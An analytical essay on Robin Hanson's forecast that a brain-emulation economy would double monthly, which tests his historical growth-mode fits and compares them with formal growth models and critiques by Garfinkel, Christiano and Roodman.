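# Robin Hanson's brain-emulation economy: monthly doubling without a single superintelligence

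## What did the 2016 forecast say, and what did it assume?

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology in which engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail and build software that processes signals as that brain does, so that the software thinks and behaves like the person. In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson (2016) asked what this would do to the economy. Futurists and science fiction writers had discussed the idea for decades, but mostly asked whether it could work and whether the copy would be conscious. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who first trained in physics and spent nine years as a research programmer. He forecast that brain emulations, which he calls "ems", would displace humans in most jobs, and that the world economy, which now doubles roughly every fifteen years, would then double about every month. This em economy might last only a year or two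 of calendar time.

### Making and copying an em

In the *Introduction* and opening chapters of *The Age of Em*, Hanson defines an em as a computer model built from a recording of one human brain's cells and their connections. The model processes signals according to those same features. If it is good enough, its overall input-output behavior is close to that of the original person.

Emulating a brain takes three technologies. Scanners must show where each type of cell is in the brain and what it connects to. Neuroscientists need a model of how each cell type takes signals in, changes its internal state and sends signals out. Computers must be fast, parallel and cheap enough to run all the cell models together. Hanson thought none of these was ready, but that all of them plausibly would be within about a century. The date depends on how much of the fine structure of brain cells the models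 must include, because more detailed models take longer to develop and need more computing power.

In his talk *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares emulating a brain to moving old software onto a new machine. A programmer can rewrite the software, which requires understanding it, or write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one, so that the software runs as it is. Ems use the second method. Hanson therefore thinks they could arrive while brains remain largely mysterious, and he expects them to be very human. A new em would have the memories and temperament of the person scanned, and someone would have to convince it that it was the emulation, since the last thing it remembers is being human. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson told his interviewer, Fitch, that the earliest scans would probably destroy the original brain.

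An em is a computer file, so anyone with the file and spare hardware can make another. The new copy shares every memory and skill up to the moment of copying and diverges from then on. Hanson calls all the copies descended from one scanned person a "clan". He expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, though in talks and interviews he has also said a few hundred.

Many copies would exist only briefly. A "spur" is a copy that an em splits off for a few hours' work, after which the copy ends or retires to a much slower speed. In the talk, Hanson gives the example of a plumber who remembers twenty years of working only two hours a day. Each day, a thousand copies of him each did one two-hour job, and only one carried on to the next morning. Together, the copies spent over 99% of their time at work.

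Ems can also run at different speeds. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. His typical em, a "kilo-em", runs at about 1,000 times human speed, so it experiences about 1,000 years of subjective time in one calendar year.

### Wages, cities and retired humans

Employers today compete for a limited number of capable people. In the em economy, an employer who wants another good lawyer can pay for a copy of one and the hardware to run it. Any wage well above the hardware cost makes it profitable to create more copies, which push the wage back down. Hanson estimates that almost all wages will have fallen to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful tweaks to em minds.

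Hanson calls such wages "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages sink to near subsistence when population can outgrow output. The economist Bryan Caplan, who quotes the passage on Econlib, considers Malthus's model a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but he grants that it fits a world where people can copy minds like software. Ems on these wages would be poor in that they would work half or more of their waking hours to afford their own existence, but their virtual surroundings would be comfortable and free of hunger, illness and pain.

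Cheap copying is also why Hanson expects fast growth. Production needs both workers and machines. Factories can already make machines quickly, but the same number of workers can't make much use of a great many more machines, so growth in the industrial era has come mainly from making better ones. If factories could make workers as fast as they make machines, the shortage of workers would no longer limit output.

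Most ems would live in a few very dense cities, with about half the volume taken up by computer hardware and half by pipes for cooling and transport. They would crowd together partly because they think so fast that even short signal delays matter. Two kilo-ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within about 15 kilometers of each other. Light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to make that round trip, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second, about the longest delay possible before a conversation starts to lag. Trips to other planets would take so long in subjective time that Hanson expects the whole era to take place on Earth.

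In Hanson's account, humans would live away from these cities and would all have to retire at once. They would start out owning all the capital, which would grow with the economy, so their total wealth would rise very fast even as their share of all wealth shrank. But people who owned nothing except their ability to work would run out of money and starve, Hanson said in his talk, unless they had insurance or some sharing arrangement set up beforehand. He thinks some places would make such arrangements and others would not.

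### The forecast in Hanson's own figures

Hanson has stated the forecast many times, with slightly different numbers. In the summary chapter of *The Age of Em*, the economy might double "roughly every month or so, or even faster". In the next chapter, it doubles every few weeks or months, after a roughly five-year transition from present growth rates. On the book's website, Hanson gives "a few weeks", based on the time today's factories would need to duplicate their own mass and on the historical trend in growth rates. That trend consists of a few sudden jumps, each of which, he told Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing*, made the economy double at least 50 times faster. In the talk, the doubling time is again about a month, but the transition takes "ten years or less". He told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that the em revolution "won't happen soon" but could be over within five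 years of its start.

The 2018 paperback of *The Age of Em* kept the main forecast. The publisher's description predicts ems "within perhaps a century" and an economy that may double "every few weeks", exactly as in 2016. Hanson's preface, which he posted as *Age of Em Paperback*, lists 18% more words, 42% more citations and five new sections, including "Foom" (slang for an AI that improves itself explosively) and "After Ems".

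Hanson was consistently vague about what comes after the em era. "Something else may happen, I know not what," he told Klein. The 2016 text gives one numerical hint, that the economy might be ready to change again to an era "that doubles in hours", but this only extends the historical pattern by one step. Fitch, in his interview, attributes to Hanson the view that a civilization based on AI would probably come next. None of these remarks describes how such a world would work or how ems and humans would fare in it, though Hanson told Klein that both would care greatly about the answer.

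### What monthly doubling amounts to

If output doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d*. With a doubling time of one month, output after a year is 2¹², or 4,096 times its starting level. After two years it is 2²⁴ times, about 17 million. Because the doubling time sits in the exponent, small changes in it have enormous effects:

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in output over two years |
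|---|---|---|
| 15 years (the present pace) | 0.13 | 1.1-fold |
| 18 months | 1.3 | 2.5-fold |
| 2.4 months | 10 | 1,024-fold |
| 1 month | 24 | about 17-million-fold |
| 2.3 weeks | about 45 | tens-of-trillions-fold |

An 18-month doubling time would be ten times faster than growth today, but after two years the economy would be only two and a half times larger. Over the same two years, doubling every month and doubling every few weeks give totals that differ by a factor of about a million or more. Hanson does not settle on one row of the table. In The Age of Em he writes of ten further doublings within a year or two. Ten doublings in one year means a doubling time of about five weeks, close to the headline figure, but ten in two years means 2.4 months and a two-year total more than ten thousand times smaller than monthly doubling would give. The forecast is best read as a range of growth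 rates, all far outside experience.

One month is about 83 subjective years for a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, so it would experience the economy doubling perhaps once in a long human lifetime, while people today see it double every fifteen years. Hanson thinks the em world would seem more stable to ems than ours does to us, and that a typical em could get through a century-long career without much retraining. He also writes that the era would feel like several millennia. At exactly 1,000 times human speed it would feel like one or two millennia, but in *Variations*, a late chapter of the book, he allows a typical speed up to four times higher, at which two years would feel like eight thousand.

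These multiples measure economic output, not the intelligence of any single mind. Hanson attributes the growth more to the rising number of ems than to innovation, and he places nearly all ems close to the range of human variation, at its able and hard-working end. He lists the idea that faster minds alone would speed up growth much among the "myths" about growth. An economy 4,096 times larger would therefore have vastly more workers and equipment, but nobody in it would need to be cleverer than the ablest people alive now. Individual ems might not get richer either. In the *Variations* chapter, wages fall along with the price of computing, and the em population, weighted by speed, grows even faster than output.

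### Method and assumptions

Hanson made one unusual assumption, that ems exist and are cheap, and then applied standard results from physics, economics, sociology and other fields. When a question got hard, he moved on to the next. He compares this to looking for lost keys under the lamppost, where there is light. He aimed to describe the new era once its inhabitants are used to it, and largely left aside the transition, which he considers harder to predict.

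The scenario assumes that ems are cheap and that they arrive well before any other software matches human abilities, since otherwise there would be no period of high demand for em labor. It also assumes competitive markets and light regulation. Hanson describes the result as a world where "no one's in charge" and things can happen that nobody likes. Governments could keep wages up and prevent much of what he describes by coordinating globally to restrict copying, although he thinks they would need surveillance so strong that it would be hard to manage.

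Hanson also assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to redesign them. Owners can switch an em on or off, copy it, erase it and change its speed, but can otherwise make only a limited set of tweaks. Much of the book depends on this assumption. Hanson can apply what economists and psychologists know about people because ems are still people, and much of that knowledge would no longer apply if engineers could freely edit minds.

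Hanson says he chose some of these assumptions because they seemed most probable and others because they were simple enough to support further analysis. He presents light regulation as a simplifying assumption of the kind economists usually make. The monthly doubling is therefore a forecast conditional on these assumptions. He called his extrapolation from past eras "clearly fantastic predictions", drawn from only a few data points. According to Fitch, he put the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. In the 2018 preface, he claimed at least a 5% chance that something like ems will be the first human-level machine intelligence and that his analysis of what happens next is mostly right. He argued that this was enough to justify a book, because if twenty books about the future are worth writing, one of them should cover a scenario with a 5% chance.

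Some writers on AI risk hold that the first superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any human, must be safe on the first try because nobody could undo a failure. Hanson's forecast gives this single-shot premise some support, since in an economy that grows 4,096-fold in a year, a mistake could spread very far before anyone thinking at human speed understood it. But the forecast economy is also decentralized, which counts against the premise. A world of many competing clans with roughly human minds may contain no single system whose failure would decide everything.

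## Does economic history point to a monthly doubling?

Economic history points only weakly to a monthly doubling. The monthly figure in *The Age of Em* goes back to a calculation in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998). Hanson divided two million years of history into a few growth modes, long periods in which output doubled at a steady interval. He measured how much faster each mode was than the one before, and asked how fast the economy would grow if a similar jump happened again. The calculation doesn't involve brain emulation and would apply to any cause of faster growth. Hanson wrote in the abstract of the December 2000 version that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days rather than years.

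### Two million years of data

For times when nobody kept accounts, Hanson took most of his estimates of world product from the economic historian Brad DeLong. In *Estimating world GDP, one million B.C.*, DeLong (1998) multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person. For the period before 1820, one of his methods inferred income from population growth. The early part of the series is therefore mostly a rough record of population.

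DeLong's preferred series also multiplies output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four, to allow for goods that did not exist then. DeLong says he chose this factor "somewhat arbitrarily", and he published a version without it. Hanson used the one with it.

Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest population figures, which came from speculations published in 1960, with two newer estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 B.C. The resulting series has 54 data points, but only those two are older than 10,000 B.C., so almost everything it shows about growth before farming depends on them.

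Hanson also used animal brain size to represent a growth mode before the first humans. The size of the largest brains doubled about every 34 million years over the past 550 million years. He acknowledged that brain size does not measure economic output, but included it as a reference point.

### Fitting the growth modes

Hanson first modeled world product as a sum of exponentials, each growing at its own constant rate. A slow term that starts out large dominates until a faster one overtakes it, and the economy then grows at the faster rate. Four terms fit the data with an average error of 1.8%. Their doubling times are 230,000 years (hunting), 860 years (farming), 58 years and 15 years (industry).

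The 58-year term has no obvious historical meaning. Hanson thought it was there only because the industrial revolution was too gradual for a simple sum to match. He therefore tried a more flexible way to combine an old mode *x* with a new mode *y*, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

C(*x*, *y*, *a*) = (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

The power *a* controls how abrupt the transition is. When *a* is 1, total output is the sum of *x* and *y*. When *a* is very large, total output is just the larger of the two, so growth switches to the new rate at once. When *a* is close to zero, the transition takes very long. This is because the total's growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by *x*ᵃ and *y*ᵃ. If *a* is small, these weights barely change even while *y* grows far faster than *x*.

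Hanson reads values above 1 as a sign that the new way of producing things replaces the old one, and values below 1 as a sign that the two help each other. The fit gives 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. It gives 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, where better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better farm tools.

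With this formula, three modes are enough. Their doubling times are 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. The average error is 1.7%.

The world economy has never sustained a doubling time of 6.3 years, and Hal Finney, a programmer who discussed the paper with Hanson on a mailing list, questioned the figure. Hanson (2000) replied that the industrial transition was only about half finished. In the fit, the industrial term does not overtake the older one until 2020, when the economy grows at roughly half its eventual rate. The model was therefore consistent with a doubling time of about 15 years in the late twentieth century, and it implied that growth would keep accelerating.

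### From past jumps to a doubling time in weeks

To project the next mode, Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would be about as large as one of the earlier ones. In the CES fit, the doubling time fell from 224,000 years under hunting to 909 years under farming, a factor of about 246, and then to 6.3 years under industry, a factor of about 144. Dividing 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by these factors gives new doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The step from brain growth to hunting, about 150-fold, gives a value in between.

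The same procedure gives a much wider range if one starts from the sum of exponentials:

| Past step that repeats | Next doubling time, sum of exponentials | Next doubling time, CES |
|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | about 5 weeks | 2.1 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | about 3 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | no single step | 2.3 weeks |
| Farming to the 58-year mode | 1 year | no such mode |
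| The 58-year mode to industry | 4 years | no such mode |

Hanson's choice of formula explains the precision of the CES result, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The CES model gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, while the other model gives three weeks to four years. Yet the two models have the same number of free parameters and fit the data almost equally well, with a total squared error only 8.5% smaller for the CES model. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), an earlier announcement of the work, gave the range as one month to four years.

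The result is also sensitive to the prehistoric data. Finney (2000) quoted a fit from March 2000, before Hanson replaced the oldest population figures. In that version, the hunting economy doubled every 130,000 years and followed an even slower mode that doubled about every 1.4 million years. Growth sped up only about tenfold between the two. If Hanson had kept that speedup as one of his samples, it would have given a next doubling time of about seven months.

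Hanson later gave the projection in rounder numbers. In a 2004 passage quoted by Econlib (2004), he put the next doubling time at seven to sixteen days. In 2008, he wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that past transitions had sped up growth by 60 to 250 times. If this happened again, he said, an economy that now doubles in about 15 years would double in "a week to a month".

These numbers are inconsistent. Dividing the observed 15-year doubling time by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. The range of a week to a month requires the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years, which gives 1.3 to 5.5 weeks. But the 60-fold figure compares farming with the observed 15 years. If industry's true doubling time is 6.3 years, the speed-up from farming was about 144-fold. Using the same doubling time throughout gives three weeks to three months for the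 observed pace and about nine to sixteen days for the fitted one. A month falls within the first range, so the error has little effect on the book's headline estimate. But anyone who doubts the 6.3-year figure should expect a slower em economy than the 2008 article described.

### How the projections have held up

Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and using them to forecast the twentieth century. The sum of exponentials forecast 35-fold growth between 1900 and 2000, compared with actual growth of 37-fold in DeLong's adjusted series. The CES model, which Hanson preferred, forecast only 22-fold growth. Its estimate of the final industrial doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years, but its estimate of the transition's midpoint moved from 2020 to about 2060. Hanson concluded that the models were less reliable about timing than about growth rates.

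The sum's forecast is impressive, but it shows only that the model could follow a transition that was already under way. The monthly doubling requires a forecast of a mode that has not started yet. Applying the method in 1700 gives a rough test of how well it does this. Someone who knew the fitted rates for hunting and farming, and expected the same speed-up again, would have forecast a doubling time of 909 / 246, or 3.7 years. Using the speed-up from brain growth to hunting would have given about six years. The fastest doubling so far took about 15 years, so these forecasts would have been two to four times too fast, but still far better than assuming that output would keep doubling every nine centuries.

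The method is much worse at predicting dates, because its estimates vary so widely that they give almost no guidance. Hanson assumed that each mode might last for a similar number of doublings before the next began. In the CES model, world product doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming, and it had already doubled 9.2 times under industry. By this count the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, and both years had passed when he revised the paper. Comparing industry with the 16 doublings of brain size moved the date to 2072, and other ways of counting gave dates from 1963 to 2162. In 2008 he wrote that the next transition was either already overdue or due by around 2075.

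In a 1999 exchange, Finney told Hanson that the analysis pointed to a doubling time of perhaps one to two years within the next few decades, followed a few years later by one measured in weeks. Doubling in one to two years means growth of between 41% and 100% a year. Growth has not come close to that, though the few decades Finney mentioned are not over yet.

With Hanson's values, the CES formula also implies a doubling time of about 14 years in 2000 and about 12 years in 2026, or growth of nearly 6% a year. Paul Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world product has taken, using DeLong's figures without the fourfold adjustment. The doubling that ended in 1960 took 20 years, the next took 15 and the one after that 20. The doubling that began in 1995 was still unfinished more than 20 years later, so growth averaged less than 3.5% a year. Apart from the pandemic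 slump and rebound, world growth has stayed near 3% since then.

The fourfold adjustment explains only part of the gap, because it adds only about 0.7% a year when spread evenly over two centuries. So the economy has not moved toward a 6.3-year doubling time as the model implied it would, and the projection of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks starts from that doubling time.

### Steady acceleration instead of jumps

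Other researchers see no separate modes in much the same data. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that larger populations produce more ideas, which allow the world to support even larger populations, so growth speeds up as population rises. This kind of growth is called hyperbolic, and unless something slows it, it becomes infinite at a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had fitted such a curve to population and got November 13, 2026.

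David Roodman, who modeled world output in this way, describes the idea with a simple equation in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*:

growth rate = *s* × *y*ᴮ

Here *y* is world product and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles. Any value above zero eventually produces infinite output, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 B.C., so each doubling should take about two-thirds as long as the last. Starting from a 20-year doubling time, the economy would reach monthly doubling after about 14 doublings, or roughly 60 years.

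On this reading, the economy would pass through monthly doubling on the way to even faster growth. Nothing in the equation would keep growth at that rate for the ten or more doublings of Hanson's em era. That would require a growth mode with its own stable rate.

Hanson rejected the hyperbola because it fit badly. The best one he could find had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But a hyperbola has fewer parameters than three exponentials with adjustable transitions, so it should fit less closely. It also leaves out chance, so a run of good or bad centuries counts as an error in the theory. Roodman (2020) built a version in which random shocks feed into later growth. Most observations since 10,000 B.C. fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of that model's predicted distribution. The main exceptions are the surge of the nineteenth century, which had odds of about one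 in ten under the model, and the steady growth of recent decades.

The nineteenth-century exception favors Hanson, and Roodman agrees that growth may well come in episodes. The recent slowdown is a problem for both. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* concludes that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-term trend. Roodman replies in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* that each earlier slowdown ended in a burst of innovation, although he says it is impossible to be sure that this one will.

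### Garfinkel's criticism

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) questions whether the data can support any of these models. Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, tested Kremer's claim that growth had accelerated in proportion to the size of the economy since the start of farming, and found very little support for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 B.C. to 400 B.C. come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. DeLong took his population data from Kremer, and Hanson took most of his from DeLong, so the criticism also applies to Hanson's farming mode.

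In his exchange with Garfinkel, Christiano gave an example of how much depends on these figures. If output grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have increased it about 13,000-fold. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the estimate for the year 0 is badly off and output only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a believable 100-fold increase, and there may have been no acceleration before the industrial revolution. Christiano accepts that errors of this size are plausible.

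Garfinkel also objects to the inference. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thinks a one-time change explains this at least as well as a long-running trend. Foragers who kept moving could not accumulate much capital. Farming societies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, and had almost no organized research. Once these limits were gone, growth could settle at a higher rate without tending to jump again. Garfinkel calls Hanson's three exponentials the "neatest alternative" to a hyperbola, but thinks it more likely that growth in earlier eras varied irregularly below some rough ceiling. He concludes that there is less reason to expect a future growth explosion than people might otherwise suppose.

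Christiano is not persuaded. He points out that growth did accelerate continuously after 1500, the only period with reasonably good data, and that Garfinkel's list of differences between farming and industrial societies does not explain why those features all changed together. He also thinks a messier history should make people less sure about the future in both directions. He concludes "maybe, maybe not" from the record, which he considers important because many people assume the future will look like the recent past.

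I think Christiano is right about this last point, and it is also where Hanson's case is strongest.

### What two or three transitions can show

Hanson's best reply to his critics is that expecting growth to stay near its present rate is also an extrapolation. It relies on a century or so of data and ignores the rest. He wrote in 2008 that nobody should confidently expect old patterns to continue, but that it would be "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". He also argued in the original paper that a correct forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand.

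This is a good argument for taking much faster growth seriously, but it doesn't establish that output would double monthly. World product has gone through only two such transitions, which are too few to predict the next one precisely. A standard statistical calculation assumes that the size of each speed-up, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from a bell curve whose center and width are unknown. Given the two speed-ups in the CES fit, the 95% range for the next doubling time runs from about 49 minutes to about 12 years, and 12 years is slower than the industrial mode in that fit.

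If brain growth counts as a third case, the range narrows to between about three days and eight weeks. Much of the apparent precision therefore comes from treating animal brain size as if it were an earlier form of economic output. Even this range assumes that the fitted growth rates are exact and that the CES formula and the choice of modes are correct. Historians single out farming and industry partly because growth sped up so much afterward, so the sample omits changes that might have started a new mode but did not.

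In *Singularity: The Trendline Argument*, a mailing-list message, Hanson (1998) gave "substantial credence" to extrapolating the trend but wrote that a theoretical model of the next change would add a lot more confidence. The best he could offer at the time was an early form of his argument about the shortage of workers.

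## What do formal growth models predict when workers can be copied?

Formal growth models predict that an economy able to copy its workers would grow roughly ten times faster than ours, doubling every year or two. Monthly doubling requires more generous assumptions than those in Hanson's own formal model.

Growth speeds up in these models because copying ends the shortage of workers. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson describes each past era by the input people could not increase quickly. Foragers could easily raise more children but struggled to find more food. Farmers could add people and tools but ran short of good land. Industrial economies run short of skilled workers, which causes diminishing returns to capital, meaning that each extra machine adds less to output than the one before. Without that shortage, Hanson argues, basic theory would allow output to double in "a month,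 week, or even faster".

### The 2001 model

Hanson had set out the mathematics earlier, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). He starts from a standard production function, a formula that turns inputs into output:

*Y* = *A* · *L*ᵅ · *K*ᵝ · *M*ᵞ

*Y* is output, *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labor, *M* is ordinary computers, and *K* is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If labor's exponent, α, is 0.25, 1% more labor raises output by about 0.25%.

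Hanson's one unusual change is to write labor as *L* = *H* + *U*, where *H* is human workers and *U* is machines that can do a human's job, whether ems or another kind of AI. Ordinary computers make human workers more productive, while these machine workers replace them. As long as computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, because one would earn less than it cost. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until a dollar spent on one earns as much as a dollar spent on an ordinary computer.

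The same equation gives the steady growth rate before and after this switch:

growth of output = (*a* + α*h* + γ*p*) / (1 − β − γ)

Here *a* is the growth rate of general technology, *h* is the growth rate of the human population, and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall. After the switch, α drops to zero and γ rises by the same amount, because computers now supply the labor.

In his numerical example, Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Technology improves by 1% a year and the population grows by 1.5%. Computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuously compounded decline of about 35% a year.

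- Before machines replace workers, growth is (1% + 0.38% + 0.69%) / 0.48, or 4.3% a year. Output doubles every 16 years.
- Afterward, growth is (1% + 9.36%) / 0.23, or 45% a year. Output doubles every 18 months.

The numerator becomes five times larger because growth in the labor supply now depends on falling computer prices rather than human population growth. The denominator halves because investment can now buy labor, so reinvested output adds more to future growth. Together, these changes make the economy grow about ten times faster. The number of machine workers grows faster still, doubling about every ten months, while the wage each one earns halves every two years.

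In this simple version, machines become able to do every job at once. Hanson also modeled a version in which they take over jobs one at a time, starting where humans have the smallest advantage. The takeover can still be quick. If the human advantage is three times larger in a job at the 75th percentile than in one at the 25th, computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows 22% a year, machines would go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years.

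### Why the model does not give a month

Hanson chose his assumptions to be conservative, and he tried several variations. If human-only jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, perhaps because some customers want a real person to serve them, the doubling time is 27 months. If he makes all the exponents 20% larger and slows general technology so that growth before the switch stays the same, the doubling time is less than six months, still not close to a month.

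The outcome depends heavily on returns to scale, or how much output rises when all inputs rise together. In the main case, doubling the machines, computers and other capital raises output by only about 70%. Making the exponents 28% larger instead of 20% would cut the doubling time to one month, and at 30% the equation would no longer have a steady growth rate. A monthly doubling is therefore possible in Hanson's model only if doubling the inputs very nearly doubles output.

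*Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) assumes constant returns to scale throughout, because a second Earth with the same workers and equipment would presumably produce as much as the first. Hanson acknowledged that growth theorists often assume constant or even increasing returns, and listed this among the reasons his estimates were probably too low. He also left out new kinds of jobs and the possibility that faster growth would speed up technological progress.

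In Trammell and Korinek's simplified version of Hanson's model, land is the only fixed input. After machines replace workers, the growth rate equals the rate at which capital becomes more productive, multiplied by (1 − s) / s, where s is land's share of output. If land earns 10% of output, the multiplier is 9. If it earns 1%, the multiplier is 99. With no land in the model, growth keeps accelerating.

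But Hanson's model is least reliable at these speeds, because he assumes that new machines start work as soon as someone pays for them. This matters little when output doubles every 16 years, but at one doubling a month, the result could depend on how long it takes to build things. How fast factories can reproduce themselves then becomes an engineering question.

In the model, cheap copies would cause a large one-time rise in output, but growth would stay fast only if computers kept getting cheaper. If computer prices stopped falling, growth would be just over 4% a year, even with as many machine workers as investors wanted. In *Researcher returns diminish*, a later blog post, Hanson expected hardware to improve more slowly in the coming decades than in the past. If computer prices halved every four years, growth in his main case would fall from 45% to about 25% a year.

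Hanson got much faster growth from a version with "learning by doing", in which technology improves as producers gain experience. He set it to match today's 16-year doubling time. Moving less than one percentage point of output from human labor to machines, so that α falls from 0.25 to 0.241, cuts the doubling time to 13 months. At 0.24 there is no steady rate, and growth accelerates without limit. Hanson did not rely on this version, because he wanted to avoid suspicion that his conclusions came from a peculiar feature of the model. That was sensible, since a model in which a one-point change turns ordinary growth into runaway growth is a poor guide to how fast an em economy would grow.

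### Why faster minds add little

Hanson's view that faster minds alone would not raise growth much follows from his assumption that an em's cost is proportional to its speed. The same budget would buy the same number of hours of work whether it paid for one em at a thousand times human speed or a thousand ems at human speed. Speed helps when tasks must be done in sequence, but it does not make labor cheaper.

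In *Researcher returns diminish*, Hanson responds to the claim that a million of the best AI researchers, each running at a million times human speed, could do three centuries of work in a tenth of a second. He points out that they would cost at least as much as a trillion ems at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them. He also cites measurements in which progress rises with roughly the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers produce only ten times the progress. He adds that most innovation does not come from formal research.

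This is a good argument against treating speed as a separate cause of growth, but it does not show that innovation in an em economy would stay slow. An em population that doubled every month would be more than a hundred times as large after seven months, which would bring much more progress even under a square-root rule.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

In Hanson's production function, plenty of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another, so jobs reserved for humans slow growth but do not stop it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones assume that tasks are much harder to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution below one. Output then depends mostly on the tasks that are hardest to improve, which they call "weak links".

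This builds on the economist William Baumol's observation that when productivity rises quickly in one sector, such as farming, its products become cheap and its share of the economy shrinks. More spending then goes to sectors that have barely improved. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Almost every task is eventually automated, yet growth settles at a steady rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income.

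*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the limit that such tasks place on research:

maximum research capacity = *L* × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

In this formula, *L* is human labor, 1 − α is the share of tasks that only humans can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is one-half, the limit is human labor divided by the square of the human-only share. Reducing that share from 50% to 5% raises the limit a hundredfold. The production function used by Aghion and colleagues gives the same kind of limit for the whole economy. An economy that doubles every month would grow a hundredfold in less than seven months, so even a few human-only tasks could soon halt growth in Hanson's em era.

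The objection is weaker against ems than against most other kinds of AI, because an em can by definition do any mental work the scanned person could do. Hanson adds that a well-designed robot body would let it do physical work too. In an economy of such workers, humans would be left only with tasks for which customers insist on a human.

Aghion and colleagues find that if every task is automated, growth in goods production accelerates without limit as technology improves. If machines also do all the research, output can become infinite in a finite time. No real economy could do that, so the result means only that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. They suggest two possible limits. New ideas may get harder to find, whether people or machines are looking for them, and physical laws limit some essential processes, such as turning heat into electricity. They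 also note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War without any visible acceleration in growth.

### Explosive growth and monthly doubling

Recent work on AI usually asks whether growth could become "explosive". Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines this as growth in world product of more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. That is extraordinary by any normal standard, but still far slower than the em economy:

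| Case | Doubling time | Growth in output over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's model before machine workers | 16 years | 1.04-fold |
| Threshold for explosive growth | 2.6 years | 1.3-fold |
| Hanson's model, some jobs stay human | 27 months | 1.4-fold |
| Hanson's model, main case | 18 months | 1.6-fold |
| Hanson's model, larger exponents | under 6 months | more than 4-fold |
| *The Age of Em* | 1 month | 4,096-fold |

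Hanson's monthly doubling is about 32 times faster than the threshold for explosive growth, so evidence that AI could cause explosive growth only weakly supports his prediction.

Davidson's main argument starts from Kremer's feedback loop between population and ideas. The loop stopped in about 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers could restore it, because a richer economy could always build more of them. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and so is stagnation.

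Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) find in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that such a loop makes growth accelerate if two numbers add up to more than one. The first is the percentage by which output rises when capital, including AI workers, grows by 1%. The second is the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research effort grows by 1%. They take the second to be about 0.32, based on US data, so the first must exceed about 0.68. In Hanson's main case, the first number is 0.77. Even his conservative economy would keep accelerating if technology responded to research in this way, and its growth could in principle reach and then exceed a doubling every month.

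Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument doesn't depend on technological progress. If output doubles when labor and capital both double, the growth rate depends on how cheaply firms can add workers. It exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. Using 2023 hardware prices and a rough estimate of the human brain's computation, they put the cost at about $15,000. At that cost, investing 20% of output would be enough.

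Under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, an economy that invested everything it produced would double in about five and a half months if each worker cost $15,000, as they estimate. To double every month, it would also need to cut that cost to about $1,300, less than a tenth of their estimate. The formula leaves out construction delays. They show that delays of a few years would only slightly reduce growth in their own case, but delays that long would rule out a monthly doubling.

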